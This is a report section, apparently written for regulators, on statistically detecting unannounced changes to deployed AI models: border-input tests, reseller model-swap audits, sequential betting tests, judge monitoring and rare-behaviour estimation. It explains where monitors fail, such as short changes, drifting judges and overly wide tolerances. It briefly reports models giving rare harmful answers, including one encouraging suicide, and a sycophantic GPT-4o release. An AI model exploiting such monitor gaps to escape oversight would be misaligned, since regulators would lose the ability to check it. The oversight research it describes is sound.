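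To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. The tester then samples each of five border inputs 50 times as a reference. Every later check takes three new samples from each and measures how far the token shares have moved from the reference. Using several prompts makes it less likely that the tester will mistake chance for a change. Three draws from an unchanged 50–50 prompt are all the same a quarter of the time, but this happens on all five prompts at once only about one time in a thousand.

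On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88, hence the claimed 30-fold saving. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 for models changed by a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. The live trials are important because the models in this test had at most 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are likely to have.

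Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. They chose cheap endpoints, so the result may not hold for the most expensive models. In a smaller monitoring trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes: on January 29, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. Such independent confirmation is rare, and it makes the other detections more credible.

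The method can fail on models that reason before they answer. Two endpoints on Amazon's platform hid the reasoning text, so the testers couldn't see the first token the model produced. Border inputs also differ between models, so a tester will usually have to find new ones after a large change.

### Comparing an endpoint with a preserved copy

A regulator that holds the approved weights can run the model as often as it likes and needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based test for this situation. They send the endpoint 100 prompts from users' real conversations with ChatGPT, once each, and run their own copy of the model 100 times on each prompt. They score each answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the copy and, for each prompt, find the percentile of the endpoint's score among the copy's 100 scores.

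If the endpoint serves the same model as the copy, with the same settings, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many in one part of the range indicates that the endpoint's answers are unusual for the copy. The test measures how uneven the percentiles are and converts the result into a p-value.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of the endpoint's answers that came from an altered model, from none to all, and averaged the power over that range. With compression to 4 bits per weight, the average power was between 0.39 and 0.64, depending on the model. For two of three models compressed to 8 bits, it was about 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate, and for the third it was 0.13. Hidden system prompts that loosened the model's safety rules were much easier to detect, with an average power of at least 0.86. This is useful for a regulator, because a prompt that disables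 safeguards could affect users much more than mild compression, which may make little difference to them.

So far the test has been practical for outsiders only with open-weight models. The European Commission could use it on a closed model if it obtained the weights in an evaluation under Article 92. It would also need the current system prompt and sampling settings, or the comparison would detect differences in those instead of a change in the model.

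### Audits of resellers

Most recent work on these tests concerns resellers, companies that sell access to other developers' models through their own endpoints. A reseller can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model without telling customers. Resellers are convenient for researchers to study because the developer's official endpoint serves as the reference.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose endpoints appeared in 187 research papers. It tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers by fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. Eleven appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model unusually poorly. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official endpoint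 and about 37% through the three resellers.

Ordinary test scores would not always have exposed a swap. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini appeared to run Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two models, they scored similarly on a set of difficult science questions, at 44.6% and 42.9%. Their scores differed clearly only on a mathematics competition, at 14.4% and 3.3%. A regulator tracking the science score alone would probably have missed the replacement.

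Zhang and colleagues also checked their methods on six endpoints whose true models they knew. Model Equality Testing gave false alarms in 4.67% of tests and missed 18.67% of substitutions. The check is small but valuable because most field studies have no known answers to compare their results with.

Newer tests are cheap even on current commercial models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose a number, letter or colour from a list. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. Using five such prompts and 50 answers to each, they could distinguish 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, across all 240 ordered pairs, though the evidence was weaker for a few pairs. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

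*KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses questions at the boundary of a model's knowledge. In a trial, it detected all 155 substitutions and gave no false alarms on 16 unchanged endpoints, though with so small a sample this is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 17%. In a field study, 7 of 28 resellers' endpoints were inconsistent with the official ones.

These results are good evidence that queries can detect when one model has been replaced by another, but weaker evidence that they can detect a developer's routine updates, which usually change a model far less. A regulator checking the developer itself also has no independent official endpoint to compare with, so it must have stored earlier outputs or a copy of the weights.

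### Changes that reach only some requests

A change that affects a fraction of requests is harder to find than one that affects them all. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls the partial kind "dilution" and the complete kind "substitution". If a share $a$ of requests is affected and the service assigns each request independently, then

$$P(\text{at least one of } n \text{ queries is affected})=1-(1-a)^n$$

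In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, $a$ was 0.16, so the probability that at least one of ten queries would reach the fault was $1-0.84^{10}$, or about 83%. When the fault began, $a$ was 0.008, and the probability would have been about 8%.

Assuming independence overstates the probability, since that fault tended to hit the same users repeatedly. If a service sent all ten of a tester's queries to the same server, they would reveal no more than one query would, and the probability would fall from 83% to 16%. Spreading queries over several accounts and locations would help more than sending extra queries from one account.

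Reaching a fault is also different from recognising it. An answer in English with Thai characters in the middle would give itself away. A slightly worse answer would not, and the tester has to rely on averages. The outputs then follow the mixture

$$p_{\text{mixed}}=(1-a)\,p_{\text{old}}+a\,p_{\text{new}}$$

so any average moves by only $a$ times as much as it would in a complete change. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of queries, so the tester needs about $1/a^2$ times as many queries for the same power. For $a=0.16$, this is a factor of 39. If ten queries were enough to recognise the complete change, about 390 would be needed for the partial one.

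With enough queries, a tester can sometimes estimate what share of requests is affected. Miao and colleagues simulated a reseller that diverted a constant proportion of requests to a substitute model. When half were diverted, their estimates had a typical error of about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. The method requires stored answers from the suspected substitute, which a tester can reasonably collect for a known list of cheaper models but not for a software fault that nobody has seen before.

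Short changes are also easy to miss. One daily check at a random hour has a 12.5% chance (3/24) of falling within a change that lasts three hours. An hourly monitor would sample during those three hours, but it might not raise an alarm. In their field study of log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues compared the latest 24 hourly samples with the 24 before them, so three affected samples would shift the averages by only an eighth of the change's real size. To push $S$ above 1.0, the log probabilities would have to move by about 8 on average, which is a change in the tokens' probabilities by a factor of nearly 3,000. The B3IT trial required a stable period of at least four days on each side of a change, so it excluded changes this short.

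A regulator could choose shorter windows and send more queries per hour, which would still be cheap, but it would get more false alarms. The published field counts therefore mainly cover large, lasting changes and can't show how often providers have faults like the ones that made Grok misbehave for a few hours.

### Interpreting an alarm

The most sensitive method needs log probabilities, which only a minority of endpoints return. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, and 164 (23%) returned them. The terms of access can also change without warning. Within an hour on September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made single-token tests of those models impossible there. It did not impose this minimum on its own interface. A regulator with the power to set the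 terms of access could demand log probabilities and short outputs, so these limits apply mostly to outsiders.

Testing only the first token can miss changes that appear later in the answer. For example, a provider might shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which would leave the first token unchanged. The prompt "x" is also unlikely to trigger a content filter or call a search tool, so a test that reliably detects new weights could miss changes to the filter or the tool.

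The tests also detect differences that nobody would want to investigate. When Zhu and colleagues applied Model Equality Testing to a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, it rejected equality every time because a space was missing at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. One of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues found at the host Chutes was probably just as superficial, since the tokens' text changed while the probabilities stayed the same.

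Legitimate changes to a model's settings can also make it look like a different model. Miao and colleagues kept the model fixed and altered its configuration, for example by adding a neutral system prompt or adjusting the temperature. Some minor alterations frequently set off alarms for GPT-6 Sol and two other models, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time under every minor alteration. The alterations they class as large include assigning the model a persona and telling it to prefer certain options, yet some large alterations went unnoticed in all 100 audits of Claude. The strength of an alarm is therefore a poor guide to how much a change matters.

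Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems, and found that the distance explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy difference. A large distance is some reason to suspect a difference in quality, but it doesn't show which version is better. An alarm based on distance can therefore go off when an update removes a dangerous flaw as well as when it introduces one.

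Chauvin and colleagues accept that their method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and propose it as a cheap first alarm that prompts a closer look. This seems the right use. After an alarm, the regulator could run targeted tests of safety, medical advice or whatever else it cares about, and leave small shifts alone if the results were normal.

The regulator could also ask the provider for an explanation, though outsiders have found it difficult to get one. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several companies about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A company can refuse to answer a researcher without penalty, but the European Commission could ask the same question in a formal request for information, and it would know from the alarm which endpoint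 and which day to ask about.

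## Detecting by queries that a given behaviour has changed

When a test for any change at all raises an alarm, a regulator will want to know whether the system has become more sycophantic, more toxic or worse at giving medical advice. To find out, the regulator needs a way to measure the behaviour and must decide how much change is acceptable.

### Score, tolerance and reference

According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a claim that a system still behaves acceptably has to specify the system, the behaviour, the criterion for acceptance and the test conditions. Tests for change give each answer a behaviour score, here a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of readers who would find the answer toxic. The reference is the set of scores for the system that the regulator originally assessed, taken from either stored answers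 or a preserved copy of the system. The tolerance, $\varepsilon$, is the largest difference from the reference that the tester will accept.

The null hypothesis is then no longer that nothing has changed, but that the scores have changed by no more than the tolerance:

$$H_0:\quad D(P_{\text{ref}},P_{\text{now}})\le\varepsilon$$

Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ and $P_{\text{now}}$ are the distributions of scores and $D$ is a distance between them. An average alone could mislead, because a system might become slightly milder on most prompts and extremely harmful on a few. A missing space at the start of every answer set off the whole-system tests but shouldn't affect a toxicity score.

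### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose that a regulator tests one endpoint every hour with a 5% false-alarm rate. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so even if the system never changes, the regulator should expect

$$8{,}760\times 0.05=438$$

false alarms a year. If the hourly tests are independent, the chance of at least one on the first day is $1-0.95^{24}$, or about 71%. Thirty endpoints would produce more than 13,000 false alarms a year, and nobody could investigate them all.

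The regulator could divide the 5% among all 8,760 tests, but each would then need a p-value below about 0.000006. A permutation test would need at least 175,000 random splits to produce one that small. The larger problem is the loss of power, since a small change that shows up weakly in every hour's results might never meet the threshold in any one hour.

Pooling the data and testing again after each new observation doesn't solve the problem either. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tried a common version of this, repeatedly comparing recent results with a fixed baseline, on data streams in which nothing had changed. Although each test had a 5% limit on false alarms, the method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. The limit applies only to a single test, and each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm.

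### Testing by betting

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, deal with repeated looks by treating the test as a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the current system's scores differ from the reference's. The test, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, works as follows:

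1. Send a batch of $n$ prompts to both the reference and the current system, and score all the answers.
2. Multiply the bettor's wealth by a factor that is large if the bets were good and small if they were bad.
3. If the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm, stop and report a change. For $\alpha=0.05$, the bettor has to reach 20.
4. Otherwise, use all the scores so far to improve the betting strategy, and go on to the next batch.

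The update in step 2 is

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_i)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_i)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

where $b_i$ is the score of the reference's answer to prompt $i$ and $b'_i$ the score of the current system's answer. The betting function $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns to give high values to scores typical of the reference and low values to scores typical of the current system. Its values stay strictly between −1/2 and 1/2, so the wealth can never become negative. The subscript $t-1$ matters because the bettor must choose $\phi$ before seeing the new batch. Otherwise it would be like betting on a race after the finish.

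The distance $D$ is the largest average value of $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ that any network of the permitted kind could achieve. If it is no more than $\varepsilon$, each prompt multiplies the wealth on average by at most

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{e^{\varepsilon}}\le 1$$

so no strategy can make money on average. Now imagine that the bettor stops on reaching 20, and let $p$ be the probability of ever getting there. The average final wealth is at least $20p$, but it can't exceed the starting wealth of 1, so $p$ is at most 1/20. This argument doesn't mention the number of batches. The 5% limit therefore covers the whole run, and the tester can look after every batch and stop at any time.

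In an invented example, the score is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the tolerance is zero, and the betting function is fixed at $\phi(0)=0.2$ and $\phi(1)=-0.2$. If only the current system gives a harmful answer to a prompt, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4. If only the reference does, the wealth is multiplied by 0.6, and if both answers get the same score, it stays the same. Each batch has 100 prompts.

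| Batch | Only current system harmful | Only reference harmful | Batch factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 3.79 | 3.11 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 1.94 | 6.02 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 4.52 | 27.2 |

The wealth passes 20 after the fifth batch, and the tester reports a change. The current system gave 15 more harmful answers than the reference did on 500 prompts, a rise of 3 percentage points.

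With a tolerance of 2.5 points, which corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.01$ for this betting function, every batch factor is divided by $e^{1}$, or about 2.7. The final wealth is then only 0.18, and it would keep shrinking if the same pattern continued, even though a 3-point rise exceeds the tolerance. Richter and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects a change larger than the tolerance, but only if the bets earn enough on average, which they don't in this example. The tolerance reliably limits false alarms, but a regulator can't rely on the test to catch every change just above it.

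### Trials on weakened models

To find out how many prompts the test needs in practice, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, on unsafe answers. They saved ten versions of each with weakened safety training. The models, with 7 or 8 billion weights each, were much smaller than the leading commercial systems. The prompts came from a public collection designed to elicit toxic text, and Perspective API, an automated service for rating online comments, scored the answers.

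With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of 48 runs. It needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds, to detect versions that differed more. The test therefore uses few enough prompts to be run frequently, but missing the closest versions about one time in five is still a substantial error rate.

To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself in 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts, and the rate stayed below 5%. They did the same for each of the ten weakened versions of Llama 3. Nine produced no false alarms, and one produced them in two of its 24 runs (8%). These samples are too small to establish a 5% limit by themselves, but the results are consistent with the mathematical guarantee.

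In the next trials, Richter and colleagues tested whether Llama 3's toxicity had changed by more than a set tolerance. They trained five versions of the model, each on a different group of ordinary tasks, such as translation, mathematics and turning code into text. They set the strictest tolerance at 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At this tolerance, the test detected all five versions in every run of up to 4,000 prompts. The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached each version's true distance from the original.

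Training on ordinary tasks raised the average toxicity of all five versions. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a Llama 3 model deliberately tuned to refuse less. A well-meant update in one area could therefore cause harm in another, which is a good reason for a regulator to monitor behaviours that an update wasn't supposed to affect.

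### How large a tolerance should be

A second set of trials, on translation, shows how much the results depend on the tolerance chosen. Translations were scored with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches one by a human. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the effect of adding a few worked examples to the prompt, then replaced Llama 3 with Aya, a multilingual model.

| | Smaller models | Larger models |
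|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, simple prompt | 0.168 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3, prompt with examples | 0.177 | 0.121 |
| Aya | 0.297 | 0.123 |
| Tolerance | 0.0072 | 0.0604 |
| Result | Change detected in nearly all runs after 100 prompts | No change detected after 600 prompts |

With the larger models, the test detected no change even though the average score rose by more than half, because worked examples alone had almost the same effect. The test's tolerance was therefore wide enough to allow a complete replacement of the model. That may be sensible for a company that only wants to know whether translation quality has changed by more than a better prompt would change it, but it would be a poor rule for a regulator that had approved the original model.

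A provider could reasonably ask for a tolerance wide enough to cover ordinary changes in sampling settings. A regulator might prefer to base the tolerance on the harm a change could cause. If people send a system 10 million health questions a day, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the rate of dangerous answers means 10,000 more dangerous answers a day. Detecting a rise that small takes far more queries than these trials used.

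Writing a value of $\varepsilon$ into a regulation would also be difficult. The distance depends on the network that estimates it, and in one of Richter and colleagues' experiments the estimates were still rising when they had used the entire prompt collection. A rule would therefore have to specify the network and the sample size as well as $\varepsilon$. A tolerance stated as a change in the rate of harmful answers would be easier to understand, but it would not cover other changes in the distribution.

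The test flagged the smaller Aya model because it translated better than Llama 3. A regulator concerned only about deterioration could use a one-sided test.

### Monitoring over months

A system may behave well for months before it changes, and a single series of bets is poorly suited to detecting a late change. Unsuccessful bets during the stable period can reduce the wealth to, say, 0.001. After the change, the wealth would have to grow by a factor of 20,000, instead of 20, to raise an alarm.

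Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid this by starting a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every observation and adding up the wealth of all of them:

$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_t r_t)$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. The return $r_t$ is the betting function's value for the new observation minus its average value over a stored set of earlier observations. A bettor who starts just before the change has no earlier losses to recover.

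With so many bettors, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the guarantee is instead that the average time before one is at least $1/\alpha$ observations. An hourly monitor with a threshold of 8,760 would run for at least a year on average before a false alarm, compared with 20 hours for the naive 5% test. Strictly, this guarantee holds only as the stored set becomes very large, although 30 stored examples were enough in the paper's experiments.

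Zhou and colleagues applied the method to a real update of an AI system that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. They used notes and clinicians' edits from the 60 days before and after the update. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the change substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure. One version used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the notes. The answers showed that clinicians needed to restructure drafts or remove irrelevant material less often after the update. Such an explanation is more useful to a regulator than an alarm alone. However, the data came from real use, so a change in the clinicians' habits could also have triggered an alarm. A regulator could rule this out by applying the method to the system's answers to the regulator's own prompts.

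Alarm thresholds may need to be set separately for each system. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies a different problem, drift within long conversations, but it illustrates the risk of applying one model's detection rule to another. A rule developed on GPT-4o mini detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one other model and 1 of 18 with another. A different rule detected more of them but raised alarms in up to half of the stable conversations.

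### Keeping a usable reference

Stored answers require the fewest resources of any reference, but they contain permanent chance errors. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts and a regulator stores 400 of its answers. The share of harmful answers in that sample will typically be off by about 1.1 percentage points. A monitor that treats the stored share as exact and collects thousands of new answers will eventually report this error as a change. Storing 10,000 answers would reduce the typical error to about 0.2 points.

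Some stored answers also become factually wrong over time, and they don't show how the old system would have answered a new question. A preserved copy of the old system can answer new questions, and Richter and colleagues' test requires one because it sends every new prompt to both systems. The copy should include the system prompt, filters and tools as well as the weights. Even then, a tool that searches the live web will return different results from month to month.

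Keeping an old version running costs the provider money, and giving the regulator a copy creates the security risks that companies already cite against white-box access. As a reasonable compromise, the provider could keep the assessed version available to the regulator through a restricted endpoint. The regulator would have to trust that this version hadn't changed either, but it could check by comparing the endpoint's answers with a sample stored at the time of the assessment.

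The regulator should also compare each week's answers with those of the originally assessed version, not with the previous week's. If harmful answers rose by half a point every week and the tolerance was one point, no week-to-week comparison would exceed it, but the total rise after 20 weeks would be 10 points. A fixed reference like this is less suitable for systems that are supposed to learn after release. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for groups of AI agents that learn or drift in use. In such cases the regulator could reset the reference after a new assessment, but not automatically.

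### Checking the scorer

Few regulators could pay people to grade thousands of answers a day, so another language model often does the grading. That model may also run on a company's servers and change without notice. If it becomes stricter, an unchanged chatbot will appear to have got worse.

Li proposes checking the judge with a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The judge regularly grades them again, and a separate series of bets tracks the gap between its grades and the human ones. Because the answers never change, a shift in the gap must come from the judge. If this series raises an alarm before the main one does, or within a set number of items after it, the tester attributes the alarm to the judge.

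Li tested this with a real difference between versions, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The new judge was more lenient by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 human-graded answers and a check after every fifth item, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 answers and a check after every twentieth item, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset, so small, infrequent checks on the judge would rarely detect a subtle change.

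Stricter grading instructions were a harder test because they made the monitored system look worse. On the first dataset, the method attributed the alarm to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. But the system had also deteriorated in half of these runs, and the rule is designed to attribute the alarm to the judge whenever both series raise alarms close together. A regulator would therefore have to correct the judge and retest the system before clearing it.

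Regulators can avoid much of this trouble by running an open-weight judge on their own computers, where nobody else can update it. They should also store the full answers, not only the scores, so that a new judge can grade old and new answers together. Richter and colleagues' method has a similar advantage, since the same scorer grades both systems' answers at the same time. They found that random scoring errors slowed detection but did not lower the eventual detection rate. A scorer that measures the wrong thing is a more serious problem. For behaviours such as deception, there may be no known way to score a prompt and its answer reliably.

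### Renewing the prompts

A fixed set of prompts makes comparison easy, but the prompts may end up in the provider's training data, by design or by accident, which would make the scores misleading. Even a secret set gradually becomes less relevant as people find new uses for a system. ChatGPT's users, for example, began asking it for personal advice.

The remedy depends on whether the regulator has a preserved copy of the earlier system or just its stored answers. With a copy, the regulator can write new prompts at any time and send them to both versions. With stored answers, it can use only the prompts it sent originally, so it would need to store answers to a large private collection of prompts at the start and draw a few at random for each test. Sending 100 unused prompts every hour would require 876,000 a year, compared with 36,500 for 100 a day.

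To make the prompts resemble current use, the regulator needs logs or summaries from the provider showing what users ask. It should also keep some of the older prompts, since people may still ask those questions. When the mix of prompts changes, the regulator has to test both versions of the system on the new mix, or it could mistake harder questions for a worse system.

### The lack of agreed standards

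There is no generally accepted standard for making these choices. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of three workshops held by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against" and said it was often unclear what to monitor and how.

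Several of the complaints concern quantities that a sequential test needs. Participants asked how to establish a baseline and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or corrective action. They lacked reliable correct answers for scoring a system's outputs, and according to the literature, such answers often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. They also disagreed about how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The document mostly records what practitioners and researchers said, so it is better evidence of confusion in the field than of how best to resolve it.

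Some of that confusion is unavoidable. Participants pointed out that useful measures depend on what a system is for, and a tolerance suitable for a translation service could be dangerously loose for a medical chatbot. A standard could still require anyone running a monitoring programme to state its score, reference, tolerance and false-alarm limit in advance. Otherwise a regulator could tighten the tolerance after seeing an unwelcome result, or a provider could argue for loosening it.

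Rao and colleagues also report uncertainty about what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly. A regulator could decide this beforehand too. For example, it could respond to a first alarm by running a fresh test with new prompts and human graders, and demand corrective action only if that test confirms the deterioration.

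## Why rare behaviours are missed

A new test can confirm that a model's behaviour has worsened only if the harmful behaviour appears during the test, and some harmful behaviours are so rare that they usually won't. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open-weight model, how to excel in life without being genetically gifted. About 2 in every 10,000 answers directly encouraged the user to commit suicide, according to the language model that graded them. A tester who asked the question 1,000 times would have had about an 80% chance of seeing no such answer.

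### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of answers and a tester sends $n$ independent queries. Call each answer that shows the behaviour an event. One query produces no event with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ produce none with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one event})=1-(1-p)^n$$

| Rate of the behaviour | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
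|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The same numbers recur because, for small $p$, $(1-p)^n$ is very close to $e^{-np}$, which depends only on the product $np$. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The service would produce one harmful answer a day on average, but about 37% of days would have none and some would have several.

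A tester with a clean result needs the reverse calculation: which rates are still plausible after $n$ queries and no event? The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a behaviour never appears in n independent test queries, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 queries without the behaviour, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the service answers a billion queries a day (an assumed volume), that result is compatible with up to 300,000 occurrences a day. To lower the bound to one occurrence a day, the tester would need three billion queries without the behaviour, which is three times the service's daily traffic.

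The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, so a regulator can't cite the 300,000 as evidence of harm. But the rate may also be above zero, and the clean test doesn't give a provider evidence that the behaviour never happens.

The rule also holds only if the grader detects every event. If it detects only a share $s$ of them, the bound rises to $3/(sn)$, so a grader that misses half the events doubles the bound. If real events occur in 1 in 10,000 answers, a grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers will also raise about ten false alarms for every real event. People can check the flagged answers with fairly little effort, but they can't read all the others to find what the grader missed.

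### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Many safety tests use a long list of questions and take one answer to each. Angell and colleagues instead took 313 harmful requests from a public collection, without any tricks to get around safeguards, and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five small open-weight models with safety training.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
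|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Each single answer was generated by always picking the most likely token, which hides rare outputs almost completely. Judged on these answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe, and only repeated sampling reveals the difference between them.

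Grading errors could account for some of the increase. If the automated judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. But even if errors alone had produced the 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the judge would have been wrong about only 2 answers in 100,000. Unless it was much worse at grading the other models, most of their harmful answers were probably real.

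### Detecting a change in a rare rate

Seeing one event shows that a behaviour exists. To show that it has become more common, the tester has to compare two rates, and each estimate has its own random error. Let the rate be $p_1$ before an update and $p_2$ after it. The number of queries needed in each period is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

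where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ come from the normal distribution and depend on the false-alarm limit and the power. For a one-sided test with a 5% limit and 80% power, they are 1.645 and 0.842.

Suppose the rate of a behaviour doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 queries. The squared sum is 6.18, the bracket is 0.00029995 and the squared difference is 0.00000001, so $n$ is about 185,000 queries in each period, or 370,000 altogether. At the original rate, 30,000 queries would be enough to see at least one event with 95% probability.

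| Doubling | Queries needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 155 |
| 1% to 2% | 1,800 |
| 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 18,500 |
| 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 185,000 |
| 1 to 2 in 1,000,000 | 18.5 million |

To detect a doubling in the rate of a rare behaviour, the tester needs about 19 occurrences from before the change and 37 from after it, however rare the behaviour is. Collecting them takes longer when the behaviour is rarer. A large stored reference sample from before the change helps somewhat. If the tester knew the earlier rate exactly, about 80,000 new queries would be enough to detect a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

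A monitor that sent 100 queries an hour would need 77 days to collect 185,000 answers, but the sycophantic GPT-4o was in service for only about five days. At two queries a second, the monitor would need 26 hours. A regulator that can set a minimum throughput, as the European Commission can in an evaluation, could therefore detect this doubling if it could also grade the answers. Even at that speed, detecting a doubling from one in a million would take 107 days. In a service with a billion queries a day, such a doubling would add 1,000 events a day.

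Testers need fewer queries if they choose questions that provoke the behaviour more often. If the rate on a selected set is 1%, 1,800 answers per period are enough to detect a doubling. This method is sensible for an early warning, but the result applies only to the selected questions. An update could double the rate on those questions without changing it in ordinary conversations, or do the reverse.

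### Forecasting from near misses

A simple count treats two refusals as identical, even if the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering one request and a one-in-a-billion chance of answering the other. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that an answer to it shows the behaviour. From the elicitation probabilities of a small set of queries, they forecast the highest one in a much larger set:

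1. Draw a few hundred or a few thousand queries from the same source as the real ones.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, $p_i$. The cheap way is to choose one harmful sentence in advance and use log probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to write it. The direct way is to sample many answers and count.
3. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi_i=-\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$.
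4. Take the ten highest scores, note what share of all the queries score at least as high as each, and fit a straight line, $\ln(\text{share})=a\psi+b$.
5. For a deployment with $N$ queries, set the share to $1/N$ and extend the line to find the expected highest score:

$$\psi_N=-\frac{\ln N+b}{a},\qquad p_N=e^{-e^{-\psi_N}}$$

In an invented example, 1 query in 100 has at least a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing the behaviour, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. With ten times as many queries, the exponent for the worst query shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will shrink to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. A tester who took one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

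The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the line is straight far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this distribution in language models but don't prove it, so the method has to be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

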